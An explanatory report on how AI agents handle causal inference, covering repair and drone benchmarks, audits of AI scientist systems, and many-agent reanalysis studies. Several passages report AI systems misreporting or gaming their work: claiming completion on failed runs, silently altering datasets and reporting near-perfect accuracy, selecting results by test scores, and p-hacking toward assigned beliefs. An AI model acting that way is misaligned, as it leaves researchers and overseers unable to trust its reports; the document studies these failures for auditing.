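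Changing several things at once can hide the effect of each. If the agent raises the temperature and adds fertiliser together, and yield rises by 10 units, the heat may have added 15 while the fertiliser took away 5. Changing one thing at a time avoids this but can miss controls that work only in combination. Suppose yield is 100 when the agent changes neither control or only one, and 130 when it changes both. An agent that tested each control separately would conclude that neither matters, so it needs to test all four combinations to see the effect.

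Even a properly randomised experiment can have selection bias, for instance if an agent compares two engine settings but reads data only from the engines that are still running.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) suggests that agents' errors come mostly from poor experimental design. Thirteen models had a budget for buying observations and interventions, and had to find the direct causes of an outcome. The researchers traced each wrong answer to the step that failed. Over 6,727 attempts, experimental design accounted for 94.4% of these errors when the hidden equations were linear and 84.5% when they were not. Few errors came from leaving candidates untested, running tests that were too small or misreading conflicting evidence. In 80% of the linear cases where existing records were sufficient, the agents failed to build a suitable estimate from them. The test does not yet cover systems with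 hidden common causes.

### Repairing a greenhouse in fifteen experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models the harder job of finding out why a simulated production system was failing and repairing it. Each simulated system, or "world", has a hidden structural causal model, about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals.

One world is a greenhouse whose yield has dropped. The irrigation system runs about 12.1 times a day, and the best rate is 25.6. The wrong rate stops the plants from absorbing micronutrients, which damages the leaves and lowers the yield. The agent can't observe the blocked absorption, but it can measure dead leaf tissue, a marker of the problem. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with yield, but only because a hidden factor, the planting cohort, affects all three. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its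 cause, and three other controls lower the yield when set above a certain dose. Setting irrigation to 25.6 raises the typical yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

The agent has to work this out within 15 experiments. It can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, and it can analyse the results in Python. It then submits a repair and an explanation, which get separate scores. The repair score is

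benefit = (result of the agent's repair − result of doing nothing) ÷ (result of the best repair − result of doing nothing),

with negative values set to zero. A repair passes at 0.9 or above. If yield is the objective in the greenhouse, a treatment that raises it to 900 scores 210 ÷ 350 = 0.6 and fails, and passing takes a yield of at least 1,005.

The explanation score averages several items: whether the agent named a valid marker of the hidden cause, how well its list of misleading correlates matches the true list, and whether it gave the right direction of effect for each control that acts on the cause. A score of 0.8 or higher passes. If the greenhouse agent gets the marker and the direction right but names only one of the two misleading correlates, it scores (1 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.83 and passes. If it names the wrong marker but gets everything else right, it scores 0.67 and fails.

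Chen and colleagues accepted an answer only if it passed on both scores. In a set of 54 worlds, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43%, its GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, each averaged over three runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights each succeeded in less than 4%. Astra had passed 90% of the right-or-wrong tasks on the hard *CausalDS* exam, where a story described the causal graph.

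The next table shows how often the three leading models found a working repair, whether or not they could explain it, in seven of the nine kinds of world.

| Kind of world | What makes it hard | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | A correlate of the outcome looks like its cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Sign-reversed | The correlation points the opposite way to the effect | 56% | 39% | 38% |
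| Collider or selection | The existing records leave out some cases | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Misleading outcome | One control moves the reported result but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Interacting controls | Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two causes | The repair must fix both | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Hidden subgroup | A treatment helps some units and harms others | 6% | 0% | 0% |

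The figures for the two OpenAI models come from three attempts at each of six worlds per kind, so the gap between 61% and 56% is one attempt out of 18. Opus 5.5's figures come from one run on 60 worlds per kind.

Confounding and selection probably make repairs harder. Astra averaged 58% over the first three kinds of world in the table and 78% over three others, in which the difficulty was a misleading outcome, a cause that only one setting could reach, or a dose that had to be neither too high nor too low. Sol averaged 50% and 65%, and Opus 5.5 averaged 50% and 58%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of confounding and selection, because the worlds differ in other ways and all of them contain misleading correlates. A repair can also fail without a causal error, since an agent can find the right control but set the wrong dose.

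### Where the investigations stopped

The researchers could grade every experiment an agent tried as if it were the final answer, and so see how far each investigation got. The percentages below are from each model's first run, so they differ from the three-run averages. The difference is largest for Sol, which succeeded in 43% of worlds in its first run and 32% on average.

| | Tested a true cause on its own | Also in the helpful direction | Tried a working repair | Recommended one | Also explained it |
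|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| All twelve models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

The two OpenAI models nearly always tested a control that acts on the cause, and usually in the right direction. Most of their failed answers lacked a second control or the right dose. In those cases the models had searched poorly, rather than mistaken correlation for cause.

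Opus 5.5 often failed earlier. In 41% of worlds it never tested a true cause on its own. It may have tested only the wrong controls or changed the right one together with others; the first column counts neither. In another 15% it tested a true cause but not in the helpful direction. In confounded and filtered worlds the existing records can suggest the wrong direction, so an agent that trusts them may never try the opposite setting.

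Once an agent had tried a working repair, it recommended that repair 95% of the time. Agents more often failed to find a working repair than failed to recommend one they had tried.

Agents do far better when someone else has chosen the comparison. Chen and colleagues also built a set of worlds in which the question names the cause and the effect, and the agent only has to collect suitable data and answer it. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of the basic yes-or-no questions right with at least one way of organising the agent's work. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90% of the harder questions in these worlds right, which was among the best scores, but it almost never repaired a system in the repair worlds. An audit that checks only whether the agent correctly analysed the experiment it chose would miss most of what went wrong there.

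### A simple recipe does about as well

The researchers compared the agents with a short program that contains no language model. The program ranks every control by how strongly its level correlates with the outcome in one batch of existing records. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of the one or two that worked. With the same limit of 15 experiments, the program repaired 51% of the 54 worlds, and the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, repaired 53%. On all 540 worlds, the program repaired 52.8% and Opus 5.5 repaired 36.5%.

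The test is meant to penalize reliance on correlations, but the program uses them only to decide what to test. It then intervenes to find out whether the control works, so confounding may waste one of its experiments but doesn't affect the conclusion. The program did poorly at stating the mechanism, and it never repaired a world with two causes or a hidden subgroup.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents. The program kept all its data in memory, while an agent saw only the latest result and its own notes each turn, though it could still run code on the earlier data. When agents could see the full conversation, Astra's repair rate rose from 50% to 65%, above the program's, and its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Opus 5.5's repair rate rose from 39% to 52%, and Sol's results hardly changed. Individual runs are noisy (Sol's acceptance rate was 43%, 22% and 31% in three identical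 runs), but the agents' poor note-keeping probably explains part of their measured shortfall.

A conventional algorithm also outperformed the models in Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, which tested whether models could draw the causal graph of a simulated system after a limited number of interventions. On the F1 score, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, the algorithm scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for random graphs. The models drew many false arrows, while the algorithm left out uncertain arrows. Deb and colleagues describe these results as a check on their benchmark, which they plan to recalibrate.

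### Drones that come back

*CausalGame* builds selection into the experiment. It tests 30 models on designing drones that must survive a flight through a hostile canyon. Each model sets the armour on seven components and can launch 200 test drones in up to ten batches. It learns how many drones in each batch survived, but it can inspect damage only on the survivors. It then submits one design, and 1,000 drones built to that design fly the canyon.

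In the scenario called the antenna trap, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. Storms hit 80% of flights and can destroy the antenna, which makes the drone hard to detect. The simulation uses these rules:

antenna health = max(0, 50 − storm damage + min(3.5 × armour, 0.8 × storm damage))

chance of detection = base rate + 0.75 × antenna health ÷ 50, if the antenna works

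chance of detection = 0.3 × base rate, if it doesn't

Suppose a storm does 60 points of damage, the base rate is 10%, and every detected drone is lost. These three values are invented. In calm weather the antenna stays intact, and the enemy detects 85% of drones regardless of their armour.

| Antenna armour | Antenna health after a storm | Detected in a storm | Survive overall |
|---|---|---|---|
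| 0 | 0 | 3% | 81% |
| 10 | 25 | 47.5% | 45% |
| 20 | 38 | 67% | 29% |

The best design leaves the antenna unprotected, but the damage on returning drones suggests reinforcing it. If an agent launches 1,000 such drones, 806 return, and 776 of those (96%) have a destroyed antenna. The agent can't inspect the 194 lost drones, of which 170 (88%) had a working antenna. It can avoid being misled by ignoring the damage and comparing survival rates between batches with different armour, because those rates count every drone.

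Chen and colleagues printed the logs of two runs. In one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B raised the antenna armour to 20 and lost four drones out of ten. It then tried zero armour, and 17 of 20 survived. The agent worked out that the antenna was revealing the drones' presence, and 82.5% survived the final flight. Its evidence was weaker than its confidence suggests, because even if armour made no difference, batches of 10 and 20 drones would show a survival gap at least this large nearly one time in five.

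In the other run, from a variant of the scenario, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash noticed that drones with weak antennas were hit only in low wind, and concluded that they needed more armour. But low wind was a sign that the antenna was still intact. With more armour, only 9 of 20 drones survived. The agent then also reinforced the camera and gun, so the effects of the changes could not be separated, and 12 of 30 survived. It never tried zero armour, and 53% survived the final flight.

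Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate across the 14 scenarios, at 68.0%. The attainable rate is 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Two scenarios lowered its average. In these, conditions change between the test flights and the final flight, and every model scored between 16% and 35%. On the other twelve, Opus 4.5 averaged 74%. Anthropic has since superseded Opus 4.5, and none of the three leading models from the repair test was tested here.

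To measure how much selection lowered survival, the researchers removed the filter from two of the scenarios. Average survival rose by 8.7 points, from 63.8% to 72.5%, for agents that worked in steps, and by 7.2 points for models that worked mainly by writing code. The best possible designs would reach about 81%, so selection accounted for roughly half of the agents' shortfall in these scenarios. Chen and colleagues suspect that selection hurt agents working in steps slightly more because biased observations led them to launch uninformative batches, which produced more biased observations.

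The explanations were much worse than the designs. Only 5% to 7% of sessions received credit for causal reasoning, which required naming both the true mechanism and the misleading correlation. Language models graded the sessions, and their grades on these points agreed only moderately. The true figure may be higher. In one of the three published sample gradings, the grader gave no credit because, according to its notes, it had not received the description of the true mechanism.

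### A working decision with the wrong explanation

In *ACED*, only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct explanation. The three leaders differed a lot in their first runs, where Astra correctly explained 22 of its 27 working repairs and Opus 5.5 only 9 of 21. Some of the failed explanations were incomplete rather than false, since an agent could fail just by leaving out several misleading correlates. Others named the wrong marker or got the direction of an effect wrong.

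Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap for predictions in *CausaLab*. Their agents study records of artificial crystals, run experiments on one crystal, and predict the resonance frequency of another that obeys the same equations. With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graph had an F1 score of 0.47 out of 1. When it could also run experiments, its predictions fell to 80% correct and its graph score rose to 0.80. An agent can predict the frequency without knowing its causes by using a variable that shares a cause with it, as long as the pattern still holds in the second crystal.

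Choosing the experiments seems to matter for the graph as well. When Yang and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-5-mini a ready-made series of informative experiments instead of letting it choose its own, its correct predictions in four-variable systems rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. Agents that chose their own experiments typically stopped with about half of them unused. Most failed runs ended with a theory that contradicted data the agent had already collected. Having the agent check its theory against those data once before answering raised the share of correct predictions from 48% to 60%.

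*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports a similar result in simulated gene-regulation networks with a hidden fault. Agents restored networks to their healthy state even when they could not explain the fault. In some cases they had the evidence they needed to reach the right conclusion but did not reach it.

A wrong explanation can cause harm when others reuse the finding, though not when someone uses the repair once, in the system where the agent tested it. Suppose an agent submits the drone with no antenna armour and explains that a lighter drone is harder to hit. A second team, flying where storms hit only 20% of flights, copies the design. Under the invented values above, survival falls from 81% to 31%, because in calm weather the antenna stays intact and keeps transmitting. A team that knew the real mechanism would foresee this and remove the antenna or switch it off.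 A team that believed the weight explanation might strip armour from other components and lose even more drones.

*CausalGame* provides some direct evidence that a correct explanation is useful. In sessions where 75% to 85% of the test drones had survived and the agent had also identified the mechanism, the final design did 3 points better than in the tests, on average. When the agent had not identified the mechanism, the final design did 4.5 points worse, as one would expect if the agent had picked a lucky batch. Few sessions met the standard for an explanation, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

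An auditor should assess the recommendation and the causal claim separately. A successful trial of the repair supports the recommendation, but it provides little evidence for the causal claim unless the trial could have come out differently under a rival explanation.

### Do random causes make the test unfair?

The names and units in the repair worlds are realistic, but the researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so irrigation can be the fault in one greenhouse and irrelevant in the next. An agronomist could reasonably object that this makes most of an expert's knowledge useless. With 25 controls and 15 experiments, nobody can test every control separately, and people usually use background knowledge to decide where to start. Here, that knowledge could even mislead an agent into testing controls that matter in real greenhouses but not in this one.

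This objection has some merit, and Chen and colleagues suggest that future worlds should let domain knowledge narrow the search without giving away the answer. But a lack of useful knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The correlation program has no information about greenhouses, yet it repaired more worlds than eleven of the twelve models. Misleading knowledge might explain part of the difference, but that would be a real weakness, because a researcher also has to notice when a plausible belief is wrong. Some models made a similar mistake in Du and colleagues' experiment, judging a drink by its name instead of the data.

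The drone game supports the same conclusion. Agents had a useful hint from the start, since it is common knowledge that a radio transmitter can reveal its position, but few of them explained the trap.

*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) lets agents use real expertise, because most of its experiments replay published measurements from biology, chemistry and materials science. Its discovery score counts results, such as the number of designs that meet a target, so an agent could do well without knowing why those designs work. A test that rewards expertise and also grades the causal explanation would settle more of this dispute. Until one exists, the repair rates are best read as probably too low for routine problems in well-understood fields and more accurate for research where the existing theory might be wrong.

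## Audits of whole research projects carried out by AI

In most tests so far, researchers gave an agent a question and scored one answer. An agent that runs a whole project also decides which data to use, how to measure success, when to stop and which result to report. Researchers have started to audit such projects, but they have mostly looked for broader flaws, and none seem to have measured how often agents make confounding or collider errors.

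### Four flaws in two AI scientist systems

An "AI scientist" is a system that carries out a research project from first idea to written paper with little or no human help. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source examples, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four flaws in machine-learning research. They invented the research task so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule (say, exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol) determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". The system has to develop a program that predicts the labels.

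To test how AI research systems choose benchmarks, Luo's team gave them a list of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, under meaningless code names, and asked them to pick four. The list included a best previous score for each dataset. These scores were higher for easier datasets, so a system could use them to pick datasets likely to give flattering results. Agent Laboratory did not use the scores. In 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it picked the first four datasets on the list, whatever order they were in. The AI Scientist v2 did use the scores. Easy datasets made up 47% of its choices when the scores were shown and 18% when they weren't, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread.

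Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training stage, so the final score no longer measures performance on new cases. To test for this, Luo's team flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. With 20% flipped, even a program that knows the rule perfectly should match only about 80% of the test labels, so a much higher score would be suspicious. In 40 runs, they found no case of either system training on the test data. But in seven runs the system had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and four of these runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Some of the resulting papers didn't mention the change. Dropping part of a dataset changes which cases are studied, but Luo and colleagues did not examine whether this would bias a causal estimate.

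To test for metric misuse, the researchers supplied two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out worse. Neither system consistently left out the worse result. Agent Laboratory mostly reported whichever measure the instructions named first. When that was the shape-based measure, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure gave the worse score. The AI Scientist v2 often replaced both measures with others it chose itself.

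The clearest failure was in how the systems selected results. Both systems run several versions of an experiment and use a language model to pick the one to develop or report. Luo's team collected 20 projects with five versions each, which ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. This change should not affect the choice, because researchers set test data aside for one final measurement. Each system selected a version of each project ten times with the original scores and ten times with the reversed ones.

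| Version picked | Agent Laboratory, real scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, real scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Publishing only the best of several test scores inflates the result more when the test set is small. Suppose that five versions would each be right 70% of the time on unlimited data, and that their test errors are independent. The best of the five scores will average about 75% on a test set of 100 cases, but only about 70.5% on one of 10,000.

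### Why the best of twenty results misleads

Result selection is a bias because it pushes the reported number in a predictable direction, towards whatever the person or program choosing it prefers. Suppose a treatment has no effect and an agent runs 20 independent analyses. Each has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If only a beneficial effect is worth reporting, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent analyses is 1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40%. With 100 analyses, the chance is 92%, or 99% if effects in either direction count. Analyses of the same dataset are rarely independent, so the true chances are usually lower. Readers can correct for multiple analyses only if they know how many were run. For 20 analyses, they could require a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025.

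Selecting cases works differently. In the hospital example, a single honest analysis was enough to produce the false odds ratio of 0.15, and more inpatients would not have changed it. The best of 20 estimates of a null effect, by contrast, lies on average about 1.9 standard errors above zero, and four times as much data would halve that distance. (The 64% would stay the same, since the p-values of a null effect don't depend on the sample size.)

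The two kinds of error can also combine with confounding. In the drug example, an agent trying to show a benefit could run both the pooled and the age-adjusted analysis and report only the pooled gain of 20 points. Because it would have selected the more confounded result rather than a lucky one, fresh data from the same doctors would reproduce the gain.

### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues also tested how well an auditor could detect the four flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed, and asked the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash for a yes-or-no verdict. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code. The table shows sensitivity, the share of flawed projects the model flagged, and specificity, the share of sound projects it passed.

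| Flaw | Sensitivity, paper alone | Sensitivity, with logs and code | Specificity, paper alone | Specificity, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67% | 87% | 48% | 58% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 44% | 78% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 76% | 56% | 71% |
| Result selection | 32% | 67% | 75% | 73% |

Overall accuracy was 51% from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% with the logs and code. For result selection, adding the logs and code doubled sensitivity and hardly changed specificity. This makes sense because the logs list the other runs from which the paper's result was selected. It is less certain that the figures for leakage and metric misuse apply to real projects, because the researchers had to plant many of those flaws by hand and altered the logs to match.

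None of the four flaws is confounding or conditioning on a collider. Logs would probably help less with those two errors, because a log records what the agent did. If the agent never examined how doctors chose their patients, the log has no entry about it for an auditor to find.

### Six days on an unpublished question

A developer could instead submit AI-written papers to a conference and count the acceptances. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that this is a weak test. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones, which is result selection applied to whole papers instead of analyses.

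Kirgis and colleagues therefore ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked researchers who had written it to grade the agent's paper like a conference submission. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. In one project, it had to find out whether changes to a language model's weights can control the model's personality traits. In the other, it had to develop an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The graders gave the agent's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

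From the logs, the team identified five recurring failures:

- poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable claim needs;
- uncreative responses to weaknesses in the research design;
- failure to abandon unpromising approaches;
- poor use of time and money, with less than half of the model budget spent in both runs;
- drift away from the instructions.

None of these is a causal error, though the first two can allow one to go undetected. Kirgis and colleagues did not count confounding, collider or selection errors, but some of the problems in the reviews and logs resemble them. In the personality project, the agent's main claim failed when it tested a rival method with the same training budget. If the earlier comparison gave the methods unequal training, the amount of training was a confounder. The agent ran this test while answering an AI reviewer's objections, so it conceded the point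 in the final paper.

Other problems remained in the finished paper. David Africa, one of the original authors, objected that the agent had no control group of models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Without one, the agent could not separate the effect of training on a trait from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The agent also measured each trait mainly by counting words typical of it, after training the model on text full of those words. This is a measurement problem, because a model could learn the vocabulary without acquiring the trait.

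Africa thought the results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices". Kirgis's team read the code and the raw model output and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Both judgements can be right, because an agent can choose its traits and measures badly, or choose them after a first look at the data, without hiding anything. Seven of the team's collaborators had predicted p-hacking (searching through analyses for a significant result) or selective reporting.

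The agents were more prone to false negatives. In the tabular project, after a few candidate signals failed, the agent concluded that no signal inside the model could outperform existing methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this inference "a huge leap". The instructions required a paper and gave no option to abstain, which may have encouraged the agent to report an inconclusive search as a negative finding.

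Two projects are too few to estimate an error rate, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A rerun of the tabular project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures, so the failures probably aren't specific to one model or its software. Both models have since been superseded.

An agent's own report of success is a poor substitute for an audit. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models using the coding tool Claude Code, in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message saying the work was complete.

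### The Jr. AI Scientist papers

A system with a narrower goal can get better reviews. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built a system that starts from one published paper and its code, proposes an improvement, runs experiments until it beats the original method, and writes up the result. They ran it on three machine-learning papers, two of them their own. An AI reviewer called DeepReviewer scored the new papers 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from three earlier systems.

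The developers also checked the papers for hallucinated or fabricated content and submitted them to Agents4Science, a conference for AI-driven research. Both reviews revealed important limitations, and the developers warn against using such systems directly. The risks they list include improper citations, wrongly interpreted results, fabricated descriptions that are hard to detect, and papers that exploit the habits of AI reviewers. These risks are broader than confounding, collider and selection errors, although a wrongly interpreted result could include a causal error.

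The high review score is also weak evidence that the research is sound. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which only ten of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed an automated review. Human reviewers still found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

The workflow of Jr. AI Scientist also allows result selection. In its second stage, the system makes up to 50 attempts and stops once a working version beats the original method. If none of the changes had any effect and each comparison were a fair coin flip, the probability that at least one of the first five attempts would win is 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%. A final comparison on data not used in the search would remove this bias.

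Miyai and colleagues criticise Luo's audit for covering only early systems without modern coding agents. That is a fair objection to applying its percentages to newer systems. But the workflow's rules require stopping at the first win, so a better coding agent would do so too.

### Many agents, one dataset

Several groups have used AI agents to repeat projects in which many human teams analyzed the same data. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for one large US stock fund and asked them how six features of the market had changed. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and 95% of the variance came from whether agents counted dollars or shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most a quarter of a percentage point.

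As with the human teams, this spread isn't an error rate, because dollar volume and share volume are different quantities. The questions were also about trends and involved no treatment, so there was no confounding to count. Agreement among the agents was just as hard to interpret, because agents that copy one another also copy any shared bias. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread, but it shrank sharply once each agent had seen the five top-rated reports, largely because the agents imitated them.

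In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) fixed the quantity to estimate, which removed one source of disagreement. They collected 4,946 analyses from four models on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI help makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more TV news hold more consistent political views. An AI auditor with access to the full transcripts passed 3,303 analyses (67%). Even among those, estimates for the TV question ranged from negative to positive. The auditor rejected the other 33% for faults such as inventing results, estimating the wrong quantity or leaving out uncertainty, so that figure is a rate of general failures, not causal errors.

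### When someone tells the agent what to find

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, telling some agents that the hypothesis was implausible, others that it was plausible, and others to look for analyses supporting it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points for TV news and 66 for AI help with programming between the most sceptical instructions and those that openly encouraged p-hacking. The programming data came from a randomised trial, so confounding was not the problem, but the agents' choices of analysis still moved the conclusion more than in the observational TV data.

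The auditor rejected 53% to 57% of the analyses from agents instructed to seek support, compared with 21% to 23% of the rest. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each under three sets of instructions to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, the question that human teams had already analysed. The table shows how many runs concluded that immigration reduces support.

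| | Neutral instructions | Agent told that it believes the hypothesis | Agent told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

When Claude Code was told to select supporting results, the share of its verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose to 90%, from 10% under neutral instructions. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%. Under neutral instructions, half of its conclusions quoted a rule that it had set in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. When it was told to select supporting results, only two of 20 did. An auditor who compared only the estimates would have seen almost no difference, so the audit needs to check whether the verdict follows from the estimates under a rule fixed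 beforehand.

A stated belief had a much larger effect in Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave each of 160 Claude agents one of two opposing beliefs about immigration, coffee, social media or gut bacteria, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. On immigration, the average estimates of the two camps differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. When Miao's team scrambled the data so that immigration had no relation to public attitudes, the camps still differed by 0.008.

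Differences in how much the agents searched probably explain much of the disagreement with the other two studies. In Miao's experiment, the camps' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged over the next nine, and diverged further when each agent picked its final model. Alizadeh's agents typically reported many estimates, and an average over all of them can't show the effect of picking one. Miao's team also compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh's compared one belief with none. A search through 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so time and cost are unlikely to deter a user from requesting one.

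In the logs, agents also raised confounding selectively. Two agents saw essentially the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration views took it as evidence of an effect, while the one with pro-immigration views attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Suspecting confounding was reasonable, and in a finished paper the adjustment would look like good practice. The bias lies in raising the objection only against an unwelcome result, and an auditor can detect it only by checking how the agent treated welcome ones.

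### Opposite conclusions that pass review

Miao and colleagues found that reviewers accepted most of these analyses. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 (86%). Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and in 31 cases (78%) most of the experts assigned to the analysis passed it. The experts did not agree closely, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They looked for any major error in a summary of the data, controls and model, so they could have objected to a missing confounder, but the pass rates don't show how often they did.

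Miao and colleagues conclude that the main problem is selective reporting rather than flawed analysis. This seems too generous as a claim about causes. They saw similar gaps between camps when all the agents had to estimate the same quantity. In that case, at least one camp's average must be wrong, even if each analysis looks defensible on its own.

To measure how selective a report is, they propose an "m-value". Agents first generate a large collection of analyses that pass review. The m-value is then

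m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with results at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it).

A small m-value means that few other analyses give a result as extreme. Miao's team calculated m-values for the human teams' reports on immigration by comparing them with 4,392 analyses by agents. If the reports had been typical draws from those analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant reports and 16.7% of the agents' own significant analyses.

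But an extreme result isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose 100 agents analyse the drug that doctors gave mostly to young patients. 98 of them ignore age and find a gain of about 20 points, while two adjust for it and find a loss of 10. The two correct analyses get an m-value of 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so an auditor who relied on this measure would flag them as suspicious.

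## Causal errors in experiments on AI models

A researcher who studies language models can usually set the treatment directly, by changing a training method and retraining the model, and then measure the effect. Confounding, collider and selection errors still occur, mostly when the researcher tunes one method more than another, filters the model's outputs or drops the runs that crashed.

### A baseline that nobody tuned

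Suppose an agent invents a training method that is no better than the standard one. How well either method works depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Say that a setting picked at random gives a score between 60 and 80, with every value equally likely. The agent tries 20 settings for its own method and only one for the baseline. The best of n tries will average

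60 + 20 × n ÷ (n + 1),

which is 79 for the new method and 70 for the baseline. The useless method appears to add 9 points. Repeating both runs with new random seeds would reproduce the gap, because the baseline would still have a mediocre learning rate.

The causal graph is

method ← purpose of the run → tuning → score.

A run's purpose, whether to promote the new idea or to supply a comparison, determines both which method it uses and how much tuning it gets. Giving each method the same tuning budget controls for this. If the agent tries 20 settings for each method, both average 79. One could also draw an arrow straight from method to tuning, which would make tuning a mediator, but the remedy would be the same.

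Using the same learning rate for both methods doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because different methods work best at different rates. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compared versions of LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. At a very low learning rate, one variant scored 64.1 on a set of maths problems, while plain LoRA scored 52.8. At a rate 100 times higher, plain LoRA scored 75.51 and the best variant 75.59.

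Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 of them (72%) reported results at a fixed learning rate. When Lee's team properly tuned nine variants and plain LoRA, the methods' best scores were within 1–2% of each other. Auditors could apply the same check to agents' papers and compare the flaw rate with the 72% for human researchers.

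Tuning the baseline better doesn't always erase a new method's gain. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) re-examined optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training. Developers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Tuning only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe made it up to twice as fast. The new optimizers were at most 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and about 1.1 times as fast on the largest models tested. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), reports that a newer method keeps a 20–30% speedup at that size.

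### Only the answers that passed a filter

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers whose clarity is independent of their accuracy. A quality filter passes 90% of answers that are both clear and accurate, 50% of those that are only one, and 10% of those that are neither.

| | Written | Passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and accurate | 250 | 225 |
| Clear but inaccurate | 250 | 125 |
| Accurate but unclear | 250 | 125 |
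| Neither | 250 | 25 |

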